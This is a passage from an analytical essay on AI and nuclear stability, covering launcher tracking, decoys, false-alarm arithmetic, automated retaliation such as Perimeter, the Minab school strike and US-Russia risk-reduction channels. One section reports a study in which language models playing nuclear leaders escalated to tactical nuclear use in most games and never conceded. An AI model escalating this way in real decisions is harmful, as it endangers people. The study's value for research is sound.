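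AI could also speed up the research itself. SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026) describes a scenario in which undersea sensing advances ten times as fast as before. By 2040, before the last Columbia submarine had gone on its first patrol, navies would have technology otherwise expected around the end of the century. The scenario is useful for planning because the United States expects to rely on those submarines for decades. But it assumes the tenfold acceleration without giving evidence for it. Even if AI designs sensors quickly, testing them at sea takes time.

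### Nets, decoys and deception

Geist has since become one of the best-known doubters. He argues that AI can help the hiding side as much as the searching side, by planning deceptions that exploit what the searcher expects to see. In 2019 he and Marjory Blumenthal called deception AI's "killer app". He has also suggested that some tracking problems may be too complex for any computer to solve, but Winter-Levy is unsure about this claim.

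Many effective deceptions need no AI. Soldiers can hang netting over stretches of road so that satellite images do not show which covered section contains a launcher. They can also build dummy launchers and drive them around. If the defender in the example adds three convincing dummies for each launcher, and the attacker still finds 70 per cent of everything, the attacker has to aim at 420 targets instead of 105. A navy can play a recording of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker, which may send a hunter in the wrong direction for hours.

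Hiding launchers better can also be cheaper than building more of them. If netting and careful driving reduced the share of launchers found from 70 to 40 per cent, surviving warheads in the example would rise from 222 to 384. Without better hiding, the defender would need about 110 more launchers for as many warheads to survive.

Thomas MacDonald, a physicist who studied the problem at MIT, has done some of the most detailed public work on tracking mobile missile launchers from space. In his doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, he found that radar satellites were vulnerable to countermeasures that were cheap or already available, and he thought the satellites were unlikely to upset strategic stability. In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (2023), he added that other researchers greatly underestimate how well launchers can hide because they assume that crews will operate them badly. His argument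 depends on Russian crews practising these countermeasures and on commanders sending launchers out before an attack, since a launcher still in its garage is as easy to hit as any building.

In a severe crisis, Russia could also attack the satellites and move its launchers through the gaps in coverage. That might save the missiles, but the United States could easily mistake these moves for preparation for a nuclear strike.

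### How sure an attacker would have to be

A disarming strike has to succeed against almost every weapon at once. Suppose the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding each of the 150 launchers, and fires two warheads at each one it finds, giving it a 99 per cent chance of destroying that launcher. If each attempt is independent, its chance of destroying all 150 is about one in ten thousand. For even odds of destroying them all, it would need about a 99.5 per cent chance of finding and destroying each launcher.

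In practice, failures would tend to occur together, because one trick that fooled the software could save dozens of launchers. A single breakthrough could also expose nearly all of them. The attacker's chance of complete success would therefore be higher than calculated, but so would the risk of a very large failure.

An attacker also could not rehearse a strike on every Russian launcher, silo and submarine at once, although an air force can test its software on its own trucks and a navy can practise following one or two enemy submarines. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who wrote with Winter-Levy in *Foreign Affairs* on AI and nuclear deterrence, asked listeners of 80,000 Hours to imagine an adviser telling the president that an AI system knew with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. She doubted that a president would simply believe it, much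 less start a nuclear war because of it.

An attacker could also try to stop the surviving weapons from receiving their orders. Winter-Levy considers AI-assisted hacking of nuclear command and control the hardest part of the problem to assess, because outsiders know little about the networks or their defences. Even a short delay in orders could give an attacker time to find more launchers. But the attacker could not safely test its malware on the real network, and some forces have plans for losing contact with their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, and Russia has its Perimeter system.

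Winter-Levy and Lalwani conclude that deterrence will probably survive unless AI improves much faster than governments can respond. If it does, a country might have a temporary advantage before its rival had put up nets, built decoys or changed its patrols. They make a strong case that a leader would not attack deliberately in peacetime, but their case is weaker for a crisis in which a president already believes that nuclear war is coming. Supporters of damage limitation see a great difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. In such a crisis, a strike that destroyed 90 per cent of Russia's weapons might therefore seem better than waiting, and Russian planners have to consider that possibility.

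### Building out of fear

Fear of what an enemy might have in twenty years can lead a government to start a weapons programme. Burevestnik and Poseidon, which Russia describes as answers to American missile defence, are probably an example, although Russia may also have wanted them for prestige.

AI could cause this kind of fear more easily than missile defence does, because improvements in AI are harder to see. Russia can count new satellites and watch the United States put sensors in the sea but, as Winter-Levy notes, it might not notice if American software suddenly became much better at analysing data the United States already collects. Without evidence either way, a cautious planner would assume that the software was very good.

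In the same example, that caution could lead a planner to seek far more launchers than needed. Suppose an attacker can actually find 40 per cent of the 150 launchers and intercept 50 warheads. On average, 334 warheads would get through. The defending planner does not know this and assumes that the attacker can find 95 per cent of the launchers and intercept 100 warheads, so that none would get through. To be confident of getting 334 through under those assumptions, the planner would have to ask for about 750 launchers, five times the existing force.

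No government would buy all of them, but analysts on both sides of the debate expect governments to build some. Lieber and Press called arms racing "nearly inevitable" as tracking and precision weapons improved. Winter-Levy, who doubts that AI will make a disarming strike possible, expects that trying to prevent one will itself become a costly arms race. Pimpale thinks the mere belief that AI could make such a strike possible would give governments a reason to enlarge their arsenals, though they might also attack each other's satellites or sabotage AI projects. In September 2026 Kimball wrote for the Arms Control Association that the United States, Russia and China were upgrading their arsenals to fill "perceived" gaps in deterrence, but he did not attribute those gaps to AI.

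A government that believes its nuclear forces are vulnerable will therefore probably spend money in response, but not necessarily on warheads. The Soviet Union faced a real threat when American submarines were following its own. It responded partly by building quieter submarines and keeping them in defended waters near home. Russia could respond to American AI in a similar way, with more netting, decoys and seabed sensors, which would threaten nobody. It is more likely to add warheads if it concludes that hiding no longer works, or that the weapons it can hide are too few to get past missile defences. No public evidence so far shows that Russia has added launchers because of American AI.

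## Does AI in warning and decision systems make a mistaken launch more likely?

A government that fears losing its missiles in an attack has a reason to launch them at the first warning, so a false warning could lead to a mistaken launch. AI could make warnings more accurate, but it could also lead officers to believe a false one or leave nobody able to question it.

### From satellite to president

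*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives the most detailed public timeline of an American response to a Russian missile attack. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, did not discuss AI, so the last column below is an inference from the work people do at each stage.

| Minutes after Russian launch | What happens | Where AI could enter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the heat of the rockets | Telling rockets from sunlight and other heat |
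| 4 | Warning crews report no, medium or high confidence in a threat to North America | Suggesting the level of confidence |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers call the president and advisers | Summarising the evidence |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options | Preparing options and casualty estimates |
| 10–15 | Ground radars pick up the missiles; computers update the likely targets | Combining radar and satellite data |
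| 10–17 | The president consults and decides | Answering questions or recommending an option |
| 17–20 | The president proves his identity with a code; the Pentagon sends the order | Checking the order for errors |
| 20–27 | Crews verify the order and launch the silo missiles | None needed |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to land | |

On this timeline the president has about seven minutes after the briefing to decide. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) puts the time at less than ten minutes, and NTI's *Reframing Nuclear De-Alerting Debate* puts it at twelve at most. The president needs nobody else's agreement to order a launch and, as NTI points out, could not withdraw the order if the alarm turned out to be false.

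Software might shorten the first nine minutes. If it saved four, the president would have eleven minutes to decide instead of seven. But the radars would still not detect the missiles until about ten minutes into the flight, so the president would spend the extra time looking at satellite data that nothing else had confirmed.

The time limit comes from the need to launch the silo missiles before Russian warheads destroy them. Blair expected American submarines to start firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, when the first Russian warheads would already have landed. A president who waited for proof could lose the 400 warheads in silos but could still retaliate from the sea, as long as the president or a successor survived to give the order. Giving up the option of launching the silo missiles before they are hit would therefore gain more time than any likely improvement in software.

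Mistakes can also happen after the president has acted. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command passed on a practice launch order as a real one. A simple program that compared the formats of practice and real orders might have caught the mistake. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites estimates that American nuclear command consists of about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The Pentagon is now replacing many of them. A promise to keep a human in the final decision covers very few of the places where new software could introduce or remove errors.

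### Two false alarms

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided that the computer was wrong and did not report an attack to his superiors. He later explained that the system showed only five missiles, and that nobody would start a nuclear war with five. Soviet ground radars had also detected nothing. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket flames.

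Petrov relied on his idea of what a nuclear war would look like, which was not in the sensor data. A program trained only to recognise rocket flames could not have done the same. A modern language model might well produce his argument, but that would prove little, because companies train such models on text that includes many accounts of Petrov. His argument could also have been wrong, since a few missiles aimed at Moscow could have been an attempt to kill the Soviet leaders before a larger attack.

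On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators saw a rocket rising off the coast of Norway. It looked like a missile from an American submarine, perhaps one meant to blind Russian radars before a larger attack. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose aides opened the briefcase he would use to authorise a launch. Officers tracked the rocket for several minutes and saw that it was flying away from Russia. It carried instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Moscow weeks earlier, but the message never reached the radar crew.

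Software could have helped in 1995, because a computer can match a radar track to a list of announced launches in less than a second if somebody has entered the announcement. But the officers settled the matter because they were willing to keep watching, and relations with Washington were good enough that an attack seemed very unlikely. Russian leaders would have even less time to wait than American ones if a missile came from a nearby submarine.

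### Why most alarms are false

Real nuclear attacks are so rare that most alarms from even a very accurate warning system will be false. Suppose a system checks every event that could be a missile, and one in 10,000 is a real attack. The system detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm for 0.1 per cent of other events. Ten million events would include 1,000 attacks, and the system would catch 990 of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 9 per cent of its alarms would be real.

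In general, if p is the share of checks that involve an attack, d the detection rate and f the rate of false alarms:

chance that an alarm is real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

If better software cut false alarms tenfold, about 1,000 would remain alongside the 990 real ones, so about half of all alarms would still be false.

| Change to the example | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
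| The system detects every attack | 9% |
| Ten times fewer false alarms | 50% |
| A second, independent sensor agrees | 99% |
| A second sensor agrees, but a tenth of the first one's false alarms also fool it | 50% |
| A real attack lies behind 1 check in 100 | 91% |

Adding a second sensor of the same quality helps much more than making the first ten times better, which is why both countries want two kinds of sensor to agree before they respond. This check works only if the two sensors go wrong for different reasons. For example, sunlight can fool an infrared satellite without affecting a radar. If a single AI program interpreted the data from both, one flaw in the program could make both readings wrong at once, and most of the benefit of the second sensor would disappear.

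The example assumes that one check in 10,000 coincides with a real attack, which at ten checks a day would mean a nuclear attack about every three years. That high rate makes alarms look more reliable than they would be in practice. If the true figure were one in a million, even an alarm that two independent sensors agreed on would be real only about half the time.

A crisis is so dangerous because an officer who thinks an attack is a hundred times more likely than usual should find the same satellite signal far more convincing, as the last row of the table shows. The Soviet Union once used a computer program, VRYAN, to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Its operators mostly gave it data that fitted what they already feared. According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), the resulting bias contributed to a nuclear scare in 1983, when Soviet forces raised their readiness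 during a NATO exercise called Able Archer. AI that assessed an enemy's intentions could do similar damage even if it were not connected to missile sensors. If it persuaded an officer that the risk of attack was one in 100 when it was really one in 10,000, an alarm with a 9 per cent chance of being real would appear to have a 91 per cent chance.

### Can software reduce the errors?

Jessica Cox and Heather Williams argued in 2021 that AI could make nuclear forces safer. As Schwartz and Horowitz summarise this view, AI can process far more data in a few minutes than people can, so it could reject more false alarms and miss fewer attacks. It could also search a country's own command network for weaknesses. Cox and Williams still wanted a human to control targeting and the use of nuclear weapons.

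The shortage of data on real nuclear attacks matters less for the first step in the timeline. Satellites record hundreds of space launches, missile tests and wartime missile firings a year, so a program can learn what a rocket looks like from real examples. It has no real examples to learn from when it must later judge whether several rockets at once are the start of a nuclear war.

Even with good software, missile warning involves a trade-off between speed and false reports. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 Strategic Command manual that Hayes's institute obtained in redacted form. According to the manual, operators can adjust how readily the system reports a launch, but the possibility of a false report "can never be eliminated". Commanders accept more false reports of short-range missiles in return for speed, because those missiles may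 arrive within minutes, but they tolerate almost no false reports of an attack on the United States. The same satellites provide both kinds of warning, so developers would have to make sure that software adjusted for fast regional warnings did not also produce more false warnings of an attack on the United States.

Some safeguards weaken in a crisis. To prevent accidents, crews in the regional system normally have to take two separate actions to release a missile report. The manual allowed a site commander to reduce this to one in a crisis or war. The procedures may have changed since 2011, but crews would still be under pressure to report quickly.

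A more accurate system may also be harder to doubt. At ten checks a day, the system in the example raises three or four false alarms a year, so its crews get used to dismissing them. After a tenfold improvement, they would see a false alarm only once every two or three years. At least half of all alarms would still be false, but fewer officers would have seen the system be wrong. This makes automation bias, the habit of trusting a computer over one's own judgement, more likely.

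The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when software acts on a single bad reading. In two crashes in 2018 and 2019, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and the flight computer repeatedly pushed it down. The pilots tried to correct it and failed. A warning system would be safer if AI could flag an alarm as doubtful but could not raise one by itself. Armed forces might resist that arrangement, because the software would occasionally classify a real attack as a false alarm. If that happened, the United States would mainly lose its missiles in silos.

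### Perimeter and automatic retaliation

Perimeter, which Americans often call "Dead Hand", already automates part of Russia's retaliation. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe the original Soviet version, an official first has to switch the system on. Sensors then look for the radiation, ground tremors and air pressure of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If they detect one and the system cannot communicate with the leadership, it passes launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. Command missiles can then fly over the country, broadcasting the launch order to other forces.

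The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty. Outsiders do not know whether Russia leaves it switched on in peacetime, how much of the original equipment remains, or whether engineers have added AI. The officer in the bunker may have orders that leave little room for judgement.

Perimeter responds to nuclear explosions on the ground, so a false satellite alarm like Petrov's would not set it off. Perimeter might even make such an alarm less dangerous, because leaders who know that their forces will retaliate after their deaths have less reason to launch before they are sure of an attack. The danger is greatest during a crisis, when the system is more likely to be on. A nuclear accident combined with a communications failure could look like a successful attack on Moscow. Only the officer in the bunker would be left to consider another explanation, so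 replacing that officer with software would remove the last check.

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, argued in 2019 that the United States might need an automatic system of its own. They feared that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones would leave too little time to respond, and that a first strike could destroy the command network before anyone ordered retaliation. They proposed an AI system that would carry out responses the president had chosen in advance.

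Lowther and McGiffin's proposal addresses a real weakness, since surviving submarines are of little use if nobody can send them an order. But to beat a fast attack, their system would have to act on warnings as well as explosions, and that is the most dangerous place to use automation. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan dealt with the same fear by giving some military commanders authority to launch in certain circumstances. That has risks too, but a commander can wait and ask questions. Automated systems can do great damage quickly, as in 2010, when trading programs wiped about a trillion dollars off American shares within minutes. The market soon recovered, but no such recovery would be possible after a missile launch.

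### Would automation make threats more believable?

A government might automate its weapons to frighten an opponent, even if it did not need the speed. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe when carrying it out would be suicidal. A leader who handed the decision to a computer that cannot fear death might be more believable, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window.

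Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In one version, Putin vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian troops. In another, he threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon if it did. Some participants read that Putin would make the final decision about whether to launch, and others that a computer would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or aircraft.

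The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 participants from the general public. On average, they thought a nuclear strike was 12 percentage points more likely, and an accidental strike about 13 points more likely, when a computer controlled the weapons than when Putin did. The share who strongly opposed defying Putin rose from 11 to 20 per cent under computer control. The second experiment, with about 1,060 people in February 2024, no longer said outright that the computer, not Putin, would have the final say. Participants still found the automated threat more believable, but the effect on their willingness to defy it was too uncertain to count as a finding.

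In the third experiment, 117 members of Parliament each read both versions of the nuclear threat in October 2024. They put the chance of a Russian strike at about 39 per cent whether Putin or a computer was in control, but they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat than the one Putin controlled. Their ratings of the risk of an accident did not differ significantly between the two versions. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less certain about a computer that nobody could bargain with, or may have found it easier to justify backing down.

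The result for the politicians matters most, because they are closest to the people who would decide, and it gives Russia only a modest reason to automate. The experiment also made the threat more credible than it would be in practice, because participants learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the automatic system was on. A real government would have to prove that the system was on, and its opponent would suspect a hidden off switch.

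The automated threat in the experiment would also be prone to error, because it depends on warning sensors that can give false alarms. Even in a crisis where one check in 100 involved a real attack, about one in eleven launches by the system in the earlier example would be a response to a false alarm.

### Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how language models behave when they make the decisions themselves. He had GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) and Gemini 3 Flash (Google) play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of different models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

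In each turn of the simulation, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. A nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe by accident, and only the side that had made the move was told that this was unintended.

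At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are designed for limited battlefield strikes, in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened a full strategic attack. The models differed in how far they escalated.

| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with a strategic nuclear threat | Games reaching all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
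| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars. In one, it had chosen a series of nuclear strikes that it described as strictly limited to military targets, and the accident turned them into a full exchange. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when losing. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other backed down only a quarter of the time.

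Time pressure seemed to matter a great deal. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won three-quarters of them. This is worrying because a president may have to decide whether to launch in seven minutes. But the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne could not fully separate the two effects. A model that is cautious in tests with plenty of time could still behave differently when time is short.

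The rules of Payne's game encouraged escalation. A side that acted more aggressively than its opponent gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. In some scenarios, models were told that their opportunity might not come again. A player that only wanted to win had good reason to use nuclear weapons, and the models had nothing personal to lose. Payne also had no human players for comparison, and people escalate in games too. In one war game with officers, officials and academics, cited by Schwartz and Horowitz, 11 to 21 per cent of the groups that could hack the enemy's nuclear command launched a nuclear attack.

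Newer models have since replaced all three that Payne tested, as he expected, and may behave differently. Earlier work he cites found similar tendencies in older models. In one comparison, language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. The pattern has therefore appeared in more than one generation of models, though 21 games are too few to give precise rates.

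No simulation can show what a real president would do with a language model's advice. Payne notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and expects them to have more influence on choosing targets, judging an enemy's intentions and drafting messages in a crisis. A more useful experiment would put officers under time pressure, give some of them a model's assessment of a doubtful warning, and count how often they accepted a wrong assessment.

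### The school in Minab

The conventional war in Iran provides some evidence of what happens when people rely on military software in a hurry. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February 2026. The *Newsweek* article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with help from Maven, the Pentagon's targeting system. That is about one target every minute and a half. That day a strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and reportedly killed more than 120 children.

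The immediate problem in the Minab school strike seems to have been that nobody had properly updated the military's information about the site after it changed, according to Chennamkulath's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026). How much the software contributed is in dispute. An unreleased Pentagon review reportedly named three causes: the outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's AI system. The headline of International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) mentions only the AI system. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems in the war had largely worked as programmed, but that the people using them might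 be unable to keep up.

These accounts could all be true. Software can work as designed and still mark a school as a target because of an outdated record. People can make the same mistake without AI. In 1999, the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners relied on outdated maps and databases. But software changes how many targets people must check in a day. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone had time to look at a recent photograph of the site.

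Minab is better evidence about choosing targets than about detecting an attack. Officers in a bombing campaign expect to strike unless they find a reason to stop, while a warning crew in peacetime expects no attack and needs a reason to raise the alarm. Minab is therefore most comparable to nuclear war planning, where Kimball fears that AI could speed up target selection until people no longer properly oversee it. As with the Norwegian rocket, the information that would have prevented the mistake apparently existed but was not available to the officers who needed it.

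Another investigation casts doubt on the hope that AI will make targeting more careful. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined early American use of military AI in Somalia for Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians, which increased. The Trump administration also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, so the software may not have caused the increase.

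After Minab, the American command responsible for the Middle East tightened its procedures and began using more AI to check intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Like a second sensor, these checks could catch errors if they use independent evidence. A program that compares each record with new satellite images might detect a playground missing from the record, but one that compares it only with other files copied from the same old record would miss the error.

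## Have talks between hostile governments reduced the danger?

Sensors can show an officer that something unusual has happened, but often only the other government knows why. Washington and Moscow have spent more than sixty years setting up ways to ask each other. A signature is weak evidence that an agreement helps, so it is more useful to know whether officials used the agreement when relations were bad and whether anyone acted differently as a result.

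### The hotline

Messages between Washington and Moscow took dangerously long during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. One letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took about twelve hours to reach President Kennedy in readable form. The Soviet ambassador in Washington sent coded telegrams home by handing them to a Western Union messenger on a bicycle.

In June 1963 the two governments agreed on a direct line, which opened that August. It used teleprinters rather than telephones because leaders are less likely to misunderstand a written message than a conversation through interpreters. Engineers later added satellite links, fax and email.

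The hotline's most important test came in June 1967, when Israel fought its Arab neighbours. President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged about twenty messages in six days. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and American carriers sent aircraft towards it. Israel called the attack a mistake. Soviet commanders could have concluded that the United States was joining the war. Johnson told Moscow why the aircraft were flying, and Kosygin passed the explanation to Egypt.

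Two days later Kosygin used the same hotline to threaten military action if Israel kept advancing into Syria, and Johnson moved the Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast.

The hotline is also too slow for a missile warning. A president with seven minutes to decide would need a message written, translated, sent and answered in that time. No public account of Petrov's false alarm in 1983 or the Norwegian rocket in 1995 describes anyone using it. In November 2024 Peskov said that the special line between the two presidents existed but was not in use. Trump and Putin have since resumed ordinary telephone calls.

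### Rules for ships and aircraft

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often tailed, blocked and aimed weapons at each other. The American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two successive days in May 1967. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which naval officers helped to negotiate, set rules for such encounters. Ships must keep clear of each other's formations, and crews may not simulate attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at the other side. The navies also agreed to report incidents through their attachés and review them every year.

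Dangerous encounters then became less common. John Lehman, Ronald Reagan's navy secretary, said in 1985 that they were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. General goodwill doesn't explain this well, because most other parts of the relationship had been worsening since the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. Of all the arrangements between the two countries, this one has the best evidence that it changed day-to-day behavior.

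The rules cannot stop a government that wants a collision. In February 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea to contest the Americans' right to sail near Crimea.

The text's definition of aircraft is also out of date. It includes only "manned" aircraft, so the rules did not cover the American Reaper drone that a Russian fighter struck over the Black Sea in March 2023. The two defence ministers spoke the next day and the incident did not escalate. As both countries buy more uncrewed ships and aircraft, more of their encounters will fall outside the rules unless the two governments update the definition.

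### Routine notices

In the 1980s two American senators, Sam Nunn and John Warner, proposed centres where American and Soviet officers would work side by side during a crisis. A 1987 agreement set up a more modest arrangement in which each government runs its own Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, the American one in the State Department and the Russian one in the Defence Ministry. Duty officers exchange notices in a standard format around the clock.

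Most of these notices were routine, including the thousands of New START messages about missile and bomber movements. But this traffic kept the line working, because staff who use a link every day soon notice when it fails.

One of the centres' most useful jobs, under an agreement signed in May 1988, is to pass on notices of long-range missile tests. At least 24 hours before a test, each side tells the other the planned date, the launch area and the area where the payload should come down. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would keep sending these notices.

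In the best recent example, Russia's centre sent the American one a warning that the agreement did not require. It did so on 21 November 2024, about half an hour before Russia first fired its Oreshnik missile at Ukraine. American satellites would detect the launch but could not tell whether the missile carried nuclear or conventional warheads. Moscow said it had no duty to announce a missile of that range, but it had a strong interest in doing so, since it wanted to frighten Ukraine and its allies without alarming the people who watch for an attack on the United States.

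### Sharing warning data

A notice is useless if it never reaches the radar crew, and in 1995 one sent to Russia did not. One solution is to put American and Russian officers in the same room, which the two governments have tried once.

Many older computers stored years as two digits, and engineers feared that some would fail when 1999 became 2000. A Russian warning computer might go blank or show an attack that was not happening. Russia had cut off most military contacts in spring 1999 because NATO was bombing Yugoslavia, but in September it agreed to send officers to a temporary centre in Colorado Springs. Over the New Year, they watched American warning data there beside American officers, with a direct line to Moscow.

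The date change caused no false alarm, so nobody knows whether the centre would have corrected one. American sensors detected short-range missiles that Russian forces were firing at Chechnya, and officers from both countries were at the centre to discuss them. The centre closed in January 2000, as planned.

In June 2000 President Bill Clinton and Putin agreed to make the arrangement permanent by setting up a joint data exchange centre in Moscow. Officers from both countries would have worked there together, seeing launch information from both countries' satellites and radars almost as it arrived, and could have asked each other about any launch they didn't understand.

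The centre never opened. Officials could not agree on who would pay if something went wrong during the work, or whether Russia could tax the American equipment. Neither problem involved nuclear secrets, but nobody in power cared enough to solve them, and relations soon worsened over missile defence. Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev promised to revive the project in 2009, without result.

### Channels for cyber incidents

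In June 2013 Obama and Putin agreed on three ways to keep a cyberattack from causing a wider crisis. Technical teams would exchange information about malicious software, the risk reduction centres would carry urgent questions about incidents, and a White House official would have a telephone line to a counterpart on Russia's Security Council. The two governments also created a working group under a commission that the United States suspended after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

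On 31 October 2016, the Obama administration used the centres to warn Russia about interference in the American election. Until the eve of the vote, WikiLeaks kept publishing emails that Russian hackers had stolen. The warning came too late to prevent the theft, but there is also little sign that it changed Russian behaviour.

Later talks did better for a few months. After Joe Biden raised criminal hacking with Putin in 2021, experts from the two countries began to discuss particular cases. In January 2022 Russia's security service arrested members of REvil, a gang that had extorted money from American companies, and said it had acted at the United States' request. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month. That April a Russian security official said the United States had closed the channel for these talks.

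### Why some arrangements lasted

| Arrangement | Best evidence that it helped | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Explained American flights during the 1967 war | Exists; unused in late 2024, according to Moscow |
| Incidents at sea, 1972 | Fewer dangerous encounters by the 1980s | In force |
| Risk reduction centres, 1987 | Warning before the Oreshnik launch in 2024 | Operating, with less traffic since 2023 |
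| Launch notices, 1988 | Russia kept the promise to send them after suspending New START | In force |
| Year-2000 centre, 1999 | Officers watched the same warning data | Closed on schedule |
| Joint data centre, 2000 | None | Never opened |
| Cyber channels, 2013 | A warning in 2016, with little visible effect | Mostly lapsed; the centres could still carry a message |

The arrangements that lasted deal with particular events, such as a missile test or two ships on a collision course. Announcing a test benefits a country even if it distrusts the recipient, because the notice makes the test less likely to be mistaken for an attack. Duty officers and ship captains can handle most of this without asking a minister. The notices also reveal little, since the other side's satellites would detect a launch anyway.

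The joint data centre needed a building, a budget and a tax ruling before it could start work. The cyber channels had a more serious problem, because an honest answer could require a government to admit to an operation it denied.

Some measures may last because they require almost nothing of either government. None of them removed a missile or gave a president more time to decide. They have helped prevent some events from being misread, which is valuable, but they could not prevent the nuclear scare of 1983.

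The proposed channel for AI incidents would have duty officers and standard messages, like the risk reduction centres, but its subject would be closer to that of the cyber channels. A government may be glad to announce a missile test but reluctant to report that its software agent is running out of control in a foreign network. The channel would be more likely to last if officers also used it for routine messages between emergencies.

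### Talks that the war interrupted

Biden and Putin began a strategic stability dialogue after meeting in Geneva in June 2021. By the second session that September, the delegations had agreed to set up two working groups, one on future arms control and the other on "capabilities and actions with strategic effects", a phrase broad enough to include the missile defences and conventional weapons that concerned Ryabkov. Russia's demands about NATO dominated the next meeting, in January 2022, while its troops gathered around Ukraine.

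The United States broke off the dialogue with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. The two governments had met three times, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and had reached no agreement.

Military and intelligence officials kept talking. On 1 March 2022 the Pentagon opened a line to the Russian Defence Ministry to prevent accidental clashes near Ukraine. By that November the Pentagon had used the line for a specific concern only once, although the two sides tested it regularly.

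That autumn American officials feared that Russia might use a small nuclear weapon to stop Ukraine's advance. The two countries' defence ministers spoke twice in three days in October. In November the director of the CIA, William Burns, met the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service in Ankara and warned him of the consequences of using one. Burns later said he thought the risk had been real.

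Russia did not use a nuclear weapon, but the warnings may not be the reason. The front also became more stable after Russian troops left the city of Kherson, and China had spoken publicly against nuclear threats. Still, the talks in which the warnings were given may be the most important the two governments held during the war, and they took place without any arms control agreement.

In June 2023 Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, offered Russia new formal talks without preconditions. A few months later, a confidential American paper suggested ways to manage nuclear risks and what might replace New START. New Kontinent's *Experts fear new arms race after New Start treaty expires in 2026* reports that Russia refused in a paper of its own in late December.

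Sergey Lavrov gave the reasons at a press conference in January 2024. He said that the United States would first have to change its policy towards Russia, and that it was trying to keep conventional forces, where the West had the advantage, out of the discussion. Pranay Vaddi, an arms control official on Biden's staff, said that the Russian paper did not address the American ideas in any detail. He complained that Russia was linking arms control to other political issues in a way it had not since the Cold War.

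Vaddi's complaint is fair about 2024, but Washington also made arms control depend on Ukraine when it ended the dialogue in 2022. Both governments kept sending the notices during these years, but each treated weapons negotiations as something the other had to earn.

### From Alaska to Putin's offer

Trump returned to office in January 2025 and was much more willing to meet Putin. In July, when asked about New START's approaching end, he said it was "not an agreement you want expiring" and that work on the problem was starting. The two presidents met in Alaska on 15 August, mainly to discuss the war in Ukraine.

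Trump later said they had also talked about a nuclear deal including China. But the Alaska meeting ended without any agreement, and the organisers cancelled a lunch for larger delegations. On 25 August Trump said nuclear negotiations could wait until the war was over, according to *Trump, Putin Signal Arms Control Interest* (Liang, 2025). The treaty then had just over five months left.

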